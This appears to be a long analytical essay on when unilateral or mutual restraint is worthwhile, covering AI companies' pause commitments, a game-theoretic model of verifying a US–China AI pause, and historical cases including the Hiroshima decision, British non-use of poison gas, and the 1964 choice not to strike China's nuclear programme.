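One company's restraint would achieve nothing only if a competitor had an equally capable and dangerous model ready at the same moment. Suppose a company called Larch withholds its model for a year. There is an 80% chance that a rival launches a similar one after two months, and a 20% chance that nobody does that year. On average, Larch then delays the technology by four months (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12). If criminals with such a model would do $10 million of damage a month, Larch prevents $40 million of damage on average. Without any rivals, it would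 prevent $120 million.

Rivals reduce the harm of waiting in the same proportion, since patients go without the scans for four months on average instead of twelve. If waiting was worthwhile without rivals, it's still worthwhile, though it makes less difference. The argument that someone else will launch anyway favours launching only if another factor is involved, for example if Larch would lose money by waiting or if the rival is more careless than Larch.

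### Glover and Parfit on making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He thinks it would be better if nobody did such research, but reasons that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover took this excuse seriously because he judged acts mainly by their consequences. If another scientist really would do the same work, refusing the job won't stop the weapons from being developed. But refusing can have side effects, such as the example it sets.

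Glover was much harder on people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one stolen lunch. By the same reasoning, if 100 companies each publish a tool that makes break-ins slightly easier, none of them can excuse itself by saying its tool hardly mattered.

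That doesn't settle what to do when one launch gives attackers everything they need and a second adds nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. If Larch and a rival launch equally dangerous models on the same day, neither can excuse itself by saying that the other's launch would have caused the harm anyway.

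Parfit didn't think people should always do their share, though. In another of his examples, you could be one of four people whose weight will raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Or you could go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you do, someone else will take your place at the lift. Your share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. A company should similarly ask what its restraint would add, and whether it could prevent more harm another way.

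Frank Jackson gave the example of heavy traffic in which everyone is driving slightly too fast. It would be safer if they all slowed down, but a driver who slows down alone may cause an accident. Jackson thought the drivers could be acting wrongly as a group even though each was right to keep up. AI companies often describe their own position in much the same way. If they are right, they still have a reason to ask for rules that would slow all of them down.

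### What a lone company can change

One company's restraint can delay a capability, but the length of the delay depends on how easily others can supply it. Two outsiders published a copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Few groups could copy a frontier model of 2026, but the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so one company alone probably can't delay a capability for years.

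Restraint can also change who leads, because a runner-up that continues will overtake a leader that pauses for long enough. This makes the public less safe if the new leader is less careful than the old one, and safer if it is more careful. A company that refuses to pause for this reason has to believe that it is more careful than the runner-up. That belief is flattering, and every leading company can make the same argument, but they can't all be more careful than one another.

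A company that is already ahead can use its lead to work more carefully. With a six-month lead, it could spend four months on safety and still finish first, but with only two weeks it would have to choose between that work and staying ahead.

Finally, a pause can change what other people believe. A company that gives up revenue because of a danger shows more convincingly that it takes the danger seriously than one that only issues a warning. But explaining the pause may help rivals. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld it, it revealed that such a model was possible, which helps anyone deciding whether to build one. A company could avoid this by pausing silently, but then the public would learn nothing about the danger.

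### Anthropic's changed promise

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if a responsible company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a similar reason in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He thought nobody would take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously if it stopped training frontier models while its competitors continued.

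Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that let the company relax its demanding protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The company now starts from less demanding protections and adds more if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, it will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but protecting its model weights from theft by foreign states is only a recommendation for the whole industry.

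Anthropic's other reason was that the promise discouraged honesty. Its staff had a reason not to call a model dangerous if doing so would force the company to stop. Any rule under which a company judges itself has this problem. Anthropic solved it by removing the penalty, but it could instead have let someone else judge whether its models were dangerous.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer found the change unsettling. Anthropic says throughout the policy that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and he thinks "will not" would be more accurate. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. GovAI's reviewers worried that the public would lose a useful signal, because a company that stops is likely to alarm governments more than one that publishes a report calling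 the risk unacceptable and launches anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies. Even so, they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

An April update from Anthropic (2026) made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It then paused some training in the summer and postponed pretraining in November, so it didn't need the old policy's promise in order to stop. But it chose the reasons and dates itself, whereas the old policy at least gave outsiders a published standard for judging whether it should have stopped.

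In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for laboratories to slow or pause frontier development together. According to Quartz, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro wrote that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who leads, without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. They wanted several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They admitted this would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

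Anthropic thinks a lone pause would have consequences. It expects the pause to hand the lead to someone else, and it thinks who leads matters a great deal. GovAI adds that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, then by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for rules that bind all of them.

### Promises that depend on the other side

A company or country can promise to stop if its rivals do. This protects it from being the only one to stop, but nobody stops if everyone waits for someone else to go first. Each side may also be tempted to promise and then cheat.

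*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and the other's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever its rival does, getting 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had paused.

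The values come from assumptions about what governments want. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at 4. The two countries share that control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and advancing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

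### How quickly a rival catches up

How long one country can safely wait depends on how far behind its rival is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023. The AI Futures Project puts the follower's lag at four to eight months, a range based on judgement rather than measurement, and Gan uses six. Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because American companies have reportedly kept their most capable models in-house.

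If a leader stops, a rival six months behind may need more than six months to catch up. In Gan's model, the rival progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. If a rival 100 points behind gains 13.3 points a month from the leader and 3.4 from its own research, it would close the gap in six months at that pace. But once the leader halts, the rival has less left to learn as it catches up, so when it is 50 points behind, it gains only about 6.6 points a month from the leader.

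If its own research continues at a constant speed, the time it needs is

ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of that learning to its own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.133 and u is about 3.9, so the rival needs 12 months. A pause by the leader therefore slows the rival too, which the simple claim that others will just carry on leaves out.

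Gan assumed this 12-month figure, which he took from the AI Futures Project, and worked backwards to find how much the rival must be learning from the leader. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, the answer is 81% of the rival's initial progress. If Chinese companies rely more on their own research than this implies, they would catch up sooner.

### Why an agreement gets harder to police

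Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models but continue safety research, and both keep adding computers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, a country that secretly resumes development has 16 times as much computing power and does its own research four times as fast. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the follower can now close it in less than half the time.

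The fall is less than fourfold because extra computers don't speed up the follower's learning from the leader. The detection rate in the table is how quickly inspectors must be able to uncover cheating. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of uncovering it each month.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
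|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret training programme would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, because by then the follower could overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

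Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, because its rival restarts development, and 3.2 if they don't. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors have to achieve that 32% before the follower catches up, so if the available time halves, the detection rate per unit of time has to double.

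In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race, so neither will accept inspections that cost it more than 1.5. The cost passes this limit once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Neither country would renew the agreement after that, even though neither had broken it.

Halving the cost of inspections makes the agreement last until month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign. If they also commit to equally extensive safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a five-year joint pause by the US and China, from 2035 to 2040.

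A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The model's costs also leave out the security risk of being inspected. As Gan notes, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can see inside a data centre might learn how to attack it or copy what is there.

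Agreements are harder still between near equals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so at Gan's basic inspection cost the two countries would never reach a deal. Better security for the leader's research makes agreements easier. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. When Anthropic postponed training to protect its weights from theft, it might therefore also have made a later agreement easier to keep.

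### The risks of racing and pausing

Gan also estimates the chance that at least one country causes a catastrophe. The results depend heavily on what happens after one country builds AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. His main version assumes that this country can then end the danger from the other country's AI, for example with a defensive intervention. The alternative assumes that the other country carries on and creates its own danger until it builds such AI too.

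| What the countries do | The winner ends the danger | Both carry on until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the main version, a joint pause of 12 months gives a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 29% for a pause by the leader alone. So one country's restraint can achieve nearly as much as equally long mutual restraint, provided that the leader still finishes first and can then protect everyone. If it can't, stopping alone barely reduces the risk. A lone pause also can't last longer than about 12 months without the follower overtaking. A joint pause can last longer, and after 36 months the risk in the main version falls to 2.3%.

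The leader also has to use the time well. If it pauses for 12 months but gives all its computing power to customers and none to safety research, the risk is 71%.

If only the leader slows down, some ways of doing so are worse than racing. A monthly cap on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises that chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its models are most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up. Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research resembles the second rule, so it might need to bind foreign rivals as well.

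Like Gan's earlier scenario, these percentages start from a 75% risk for a single developer at full speed. The agreement ends in month 18.9 under the milder risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. Under the risks from Gan's simulations, it works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of inspection could deter the rival from cheating.

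If unrestrained development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement collapses almost immediately at the basic inspection cost, because the countries have less to gain from it. So the model doesn't show how long a real treaty would last. The finding that time to respond shrinks is more reliable, since it follows from continued growth in computing power. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement in the main example would end earlier, at month 10.9. If a pause discouraged investors from buying chips, the agreement would end later.

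Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worth so much only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders or help China?

Others share Cohere's fear that a slowdown would protect the leading firms. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns in WKAR's report that when powerful companies take control of a market, their challengers can only sell to a leader or close. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, urges scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

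Whether a slowdown lets smaller companies catch up depends on what it restricts. A limit on how capable any AI model may be lets them catch up, but a freeze on everyone's progress does not. In Gan's model, a company six months behind catches up within a year under such a limit. But more companies would then have AI models as dangerous as the leaders' current ones, so protecting competition this way would make the public less safe.

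Smaller American companies worry that they would have to stop too, while opponents who worry about China expect Chinese companies to continue. President Trump wrote of the proposed slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". An American freeze that bound every domestic company but no foreign one could both hold back the leaders' challengers at home and let Chinese companies catch up.

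However, a leader may be able to slow down and still keep its lead. In Gan's model, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to 5%, put 25% into safety research and still finish first. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 41%. Most of the remaining danger would come from the follower, so the result is more reassuring about losing the race than about what a reckless rival might build.

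Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, proposes that the United States and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI won't escape human control. An authoritarian government has its own reasons to fear losing control of an AI, but it would still have to trust that the other side had stopped.

Amodei thinks an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't be "militarily existential". Gan's results suggest that verification becomes harder with every month of a full pause. A limited agreement, such as one to test new models before using them, would need less inspection because a country that broke it might gain only a few weeks, but it would also prevent less. If neither kind of agreement is possible, a government could accept the risk, race, or try to stop its rival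 by force, as American officials considered doing to China's nuclear programme before deciding against it in 1964.

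## What do wartime decisions about using weapons show?

When American officials decided in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme, they had to guess what either choice would lead to. Historians know what happened after that decision, but can only estimate what would have happened after an attack. The same is true of the American decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and of the British and German decisions not to use their stockpiles of poison gas against each other in the Second World War.

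### How historians test a "what if"

Most claims about causes imply a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who says that the atomic bombs ended the war with Japan means that it would have lasted longer without them. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as a parlour game, partly because people tend to imagine whatever past suits their argument. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) takes that danger seriously but thinks historians can reduce it by following certain rules.

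Counterfactuals should change as little of history as possible. The man who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could easily have missed, so it makes sense to ask whether the First World War would have broken out if he had. Asking whether a democratic Soviet Union would have fought the Cold War makes less sense, because the Soviet Union could have been democratic in 1945 only if much of its earlier history had been different. An alternative is more realistic if leaders at the time came close to choosing it. Paul Schroeder, whom Levy cites, thinks historians should also examine options that leaders overlooked.

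Predictions should also be short-range. If a story has four steps and each is 80% likely given the one before, the whole story is only 41% likely. Later events can also return history to its old course. Many people describe the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that Pleikus were "like streetcars", because anyone who missed one could expect another shortly.

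Historians also need to say which alternative they are comparing a decision with. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (Jeong, 2025) treats causal claims in history as claims about both what happened and what could have happened instead. Historians may judge the bombing of Hiroshima very differently depending on whether they compare it with an invasion of Japan, a blockade or a harmless demonstration.

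The choice of cases can mislead people as well. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes repeated the tests in three well-known political studies, using cases she had selected without regard to their outcomes, and each time her conclusions differed from the original study's. *Insights and Pitfalls* also warns about studies built on extreme cases. Decisions about weapons usually become famous because a city burned or a catastrophe seemed close. An official who rejects a weapon in a short memo leaves much less for historians to find, and governments may keep the memo secret. Officials used the weapon in one of the three cases here and held back in the other two, so the outcomes at least vary. But three famous cases can't show how often restraint turns out well.

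### The atomic bomb was going to be used

The closest thing to a presidential order to bomb Hiroshima is a letter that General Thomas Handy, the army's acting chief of staff, sent on 25 July 1945 to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Handy told Spaatz to drop the first atomic bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) reproduces the letter, which lists Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as possible targets. Spaatz's forces were to drop more bombs on these cities as soon as the Manhattan Project's staff had them ready.

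Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, drafted the order. According to Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945), President Truman and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. But OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* (1945) notes that the order itself mentions only the approval of Stimson and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff.

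Because the order covered every bomb, nobody had to decide again after Hiroshima. Three days later, on 9 August, a crew set out to bomb Kokura, found it hidden by cloud and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead. In his memoirs, quoted on the blog Isegoria, Groves described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference", or "basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans".

Those plans were much older than Truman's presidency. In July 1941 the science adviser Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be a thousand times more powerful than existing explosives and that its use "might be determining". In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Truman became president in April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the project, as Groves recalled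 in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project. By then the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion. Using the bomb was therefore the default, and Truman would have had to intervene to stop it. He was still responsible, since he could have done so, but anyone who preferred an alternative had to persuade him to change a plan already under way.

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. One of them was Leo Szilard, who had campaigned before the war to keep atomic research secret. The group argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries less willing to trust America with international control of atomic weapons.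 They thought this loss of trust might outweigh the American lives the attack saved. If the chances of international control were poor, they saw a case for postponing even the demonstration, because this would delay the arms race.

Their report came after Stimson's advisers, the Interim Committee, had already agreed that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. On 6 June, Stimson briefed Truman on the committee's views, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Ten days later, the committee's scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials also worried that the bomb might fail during a demonstration, or that the Japanese would move prisoners of war to the site.

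These were serious objections, but Truman never had to weigh them against the scientists' case. WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, says that scientists who favoured a demonstration couldn't get a meeting with him and that he never learned of their reservations. Groves didn't think Truman had missed much. In a 1963 interview with Fred Freed, hosted on the website Nuclear Secrecy, Groves said that these scientists were less busy than others on the project and so had time for "academic discussions". They may well have had more time to think, but because using the bomb was the default, people too busy to consider the alternatives could carry on without doing so.

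The default changed on 10 August, when Groves told Marshall that a third bomb might be ready by 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released upon Japan without express authority from the President". *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) connects this note to a cabinet meeting the same day, where Truman said he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and didn't like killing "all those kids".

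After that, a third bomb would be dropped only if Truman ordered it, whereas before it would have been dropped unless someone stopped it. His reason had also applied to the first two bombs, but by 10 August he had seen the results, and Japan had offered to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The halt didn't cover ordinary bombs, which American aircraft dropped on several Japanese cities on 14 August. It also might not have been permanent. According to a British diplomat, Truman said that same day, before he learned that Japan had accepted the surrender terms, that he would have to order an atomic attack on Tokyo.

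### Deaths while the war continued

Stimson gave the best-known defence of the bombings in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947, arguing that waiting would also have killed people. He wrote that the alternative was an invasion, that fighting might have continued until late 1946 or longer, and that he had heard it could cause more than a million American casualties, including the wounded. The bombs had also ended the fire raids and the blockade, which were killing Japanese civilians.

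Levy observes that political leaders often defend a policy by describing the disasters that another choice would have brought, and Stimson was defending his own policy. Bernstein later found that in June 1945 military planners had expected an invasion to kill at most about 46,000 Americans. But Japan then sent many more troops to Kyushu, the island where the Americans planned to land first, on 1 November, and this soon made the estimates out of date.

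Stimson's figures also left out most of the people who were dying. Japan still occupied much of China and South-East Asia, where fighting, hunger and forced labour were killing civilians. Robert Newman estimated in 1995 that more than 250,000 people, most of them Asian, were dying each month. Richard Frank put the minimum at more than 100,000 a month, and thought 250,000 more likely. These estimates rest on rough totals for places without reliable records. They also don't show how many people an earlier surrender would have saved, because hunger and disease continue to kill people after the fighting stops.

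The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. If each further month of war would have killed between 100,000 and 250,000, the bombings had to shorten the war by between two and nine weeks to prevent as many deaths as they caused. Comparing only deaths leaves out the objection, which Quinn's argument about the body would support, that the people of Hiroshima hadn't agreed to die so that others could live.

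The atomic bombs may not have shortened the war by that much. In July 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or even a plan for an invasion. This suited officers who wanted an independent air force, because it suggested that ordinary bombing and blockade had been enough.

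The atomic bombs may have saved lives even if the survey is right, though people often cite it as proof that the bombs saved nobody. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, eleven weeks before 1 November. At 100,000 to 250,000 deaths a month, another eleven weeks of war would have killed roughly 260,000 to 640,000 people, not counting deaths from further bombing in Japan. If those monthly figures are anywhere near right, a war lasting until 1 November would have killed more people in those extra weeks than the two bombs did.

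In a 1995 article, Bernstein doubted the survey's conclusion because many of the survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders didn't support it. Prince Konoe, a former prime minister, thought the war would probably have lasted through the year. On the survey's assumptions, Bernstein considered a surrender before November possible but far from certain.

The survey's hypothetical also left out the Soviet attack, when it only needed to leave out the bombs. Stalin had promised at Yalta to enter the war and would almost certainly have done so without Hiroshima, perhaps a few days later. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has argued that the Soviet attack, which began on 9 August, did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. If the Soviet attack alone would have ended the war within a week or two, the bombs may have killed more people than they saved.

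Bernstein thought the war would very likely have ended before November if the Americans had promised that Japan could keep its emperor, waited for the Soviet attack and continued the blockade and conventional bombing. He stressed that American leaders weren't looking for a way to avoid using the atomic bomb, so they had little reason to try this combination. The alternative is realistic in that each part was available and had been discussed by officials. The number of people who would have died while the Americans found out whether it worked is harder to estimate.

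Groves would have advised delaying the Kyushu landing if a bomb had been due a few days after the date set for it. But he told Stimson and Marshall that it would be a serious mistake to postpone a feasible operation merely in the hope of having a bomb later.

### Why Britain didn't use poison gas

For gas, by contrast, the default was not to use it. Britain had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, and its government had repeatedly promised not to use gas unless the enemy did first. Anyone who wanted to use it before then had to overturn that policy.

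In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against troops as they landed. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes his colleagues' replies. The director of home defence wrote that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and that retaliation would be very serious in an "overcrowded little island". Dill's own chief of staff said that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill backed Dill, but the invasion never came. By October officials were preparing an immediate reply to a German gas attack, as the title of the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) indicates.

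Churchill came back to the idea of using poison gas on 6 July 1944. Germany had begun firing V-1 flying bombs at London three weeks earlier, and he expected larger rockets to follow. In a minute to Hastings Ismay, his chief military assistant, he asked for the question to be studied "in cold blood by sensible people". He wrote that he wouldn't use gas unless it was a matter of life or death for Britain or using it would shorten the war by a year. He thought moral objections absurd, because everyone had used gas in the previous war.

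Churchill's military planners reported on 26 July and advised against using gas. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, says their reasons were entirely military. The Allies needed to advance quickly through France, and contaminated ground would have slowed them. Germany could also have retaliated against London. Churchill gave way, complaining that he couldn't "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". V-1s and V-2 rockets eventually killed about 9,000 people in Britain. Nobody can show how many of those people gas would have saved, or how many more would have died in a gas war.

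Historians explain this restraint in at least four ways. Lewis, a British MP who has studied the wartime papers, credits mutual deterrence and thinks the 1925 protocol had virtually no effect. Churchill wrote that fear of retaliation was the only reason Germany hadn't used gas against Britain. Japan's conduct fits this explanation, since it used gas in China, which couldn't retaliate with gas. Germany may also have been deterred by a mistaken belief about Allied weapons. It had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but in 1943 a German chemical expert told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too.

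But deterrence explains less about why the United States didn't use gas in the Pacific in 1945. Japan by then had little ability to retaliate, and American officers considered using gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. In 1943, President Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first, so American generals would have had to reverse a declared policy.

A second explanation is that the armies weren't ready. Britain had little gas in 1940, and few commanders on either side had trained for a war in which both used it. In a 1974 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, a source similarly thought the planners might have reached a different conclusion in July 1944 if work on anthrax, which the British code-named "N", had been a year further ahead. But Lewis, in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, points out that Churchill had asked the planners about gas, not germ warfare.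 Unreadiness is also a weaker explanation for 1944 than for 1940, because Britain had by then built up large stocks of gas. Churchill had proposed cutting the number of people who made it, but the Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare persuaded him to keep them all until after the Normandy landings.

Jeffrey Legro looked instead at the habits and beliefs of the armed forces. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), he compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had accepted limits on all three before the war, and each side could retaliate in kind, yet only the limit on gas held. Legro argued that navies and air forces escalated where a weapon suited the way they already wanted to fight. Most army officers thought gas got in the way of attack and movement. By comparing limits that failed with one that held, Legro avoided the mistake Geddes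 warned about.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why people had singled out gas when high explosives and fire kill at least as horribly. He traced the prohibition to earlier treaties and to a growing belief that civilised countries didn't use such weapons. This belief could restrain even leaders who didn't share it. It made officers less willing to prepare for gas warfare, and so less ready to use gas, and anyone who proposed using it had to explain why.

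The British papers don't clearly favour one of these explanations. In 1940 the director of home defence gave a moral reason and a military one against using gas in the same sentence. In 1944 the planners gave only military reasons, but Churchill's complaint about parsons suggests that he expected moral opposition as well. It's fairly safe to say that fear of retaliation mattered, but it's harder to show that this fear would have been enough to prevent the use of gas if officers had liked the weapon and nobody had thought it worse than others.

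### The strike on China that didn't happen

American officials considered bombing China's nuclear plants when the two countries were not at war. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what those officials feared and why they held back.

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Officials feared that China's neighbours would lose confidence in American protection and move closer to Beijing, and that India and Japan would build their own bombs. One State Department official suggested helping India to test a bomb first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea, saying it would start the United States down a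 "jungle path".

In April 1963 the military chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks and the use of a small nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open military force was unrealistic without Soviet help. Kennedy sought that help, but in July the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy that a nuclear China would become "more restrained". In September, officials from Taiwan proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down, and said he didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

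Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Bundy later called the discussions "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and Lawrence Freedman doubts that the president was pressing for a strike. Burr and Richelson show that the military did at least plan an attack. The Pentagon asked for a plan in July 1963, and the military chiefs completed one in December.

Until late 1963, hardly anyone in the U.S. government had examined what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, an Asia specialist at the State Department, concluded that it would change little. Because China could hit few American targets and American forces could destroy much of China, he thought its leaders would probably keep the bomb to deter an attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his finding that "present policies require no change". Burr and Richelson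 give his study less credit than the article's title does.

In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, this time of an attack on China's nuclear plants. He saw some advantages, such as removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But the Americans might not know where all the plants were, and China would probably rebuild them underground and defend them better. He thought an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years and would risk serious diplomatic damage and retaliation against Taiwan or American bases.

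George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later objected that Johnson had underestimated the danger. He argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in the near term.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy, Rusk, the CIA director and the defence secretary agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the option of attacking if war broke out with China and suggested approaching the Soviet Union again. President Lyndon Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the United States or the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

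Careful analysis alone doesn't explain the decision. The president was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union wouldn't help. Burr and Richelson found a summary of Robert Johnson's work that certainly reached the president, but nobody knows how much it influenced him. Doing nothing was also the default, and each of the other reasons made it easier to accept.

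Much of the intelligence behind the planning was wrong. China used enriched uranium for its October 1964 test, and a plant at Lanzhou had begun producing it by January. American analysts thought China would use plutonium, and believed a plant at Baotou contained a reactor that was making it. A commando raid on Baotou later that year would therefore probably not have prevented the test. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists predicted one "sometime within the next six to eight months".

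The forecasts of China's behaviour were much more accurate. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb didn't lead it to attack its neighbours. Burr and Richelson think the test may even have helped bring China and the United States closer. The fear that other countries would follow was partly right, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Japan never built one. Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good".

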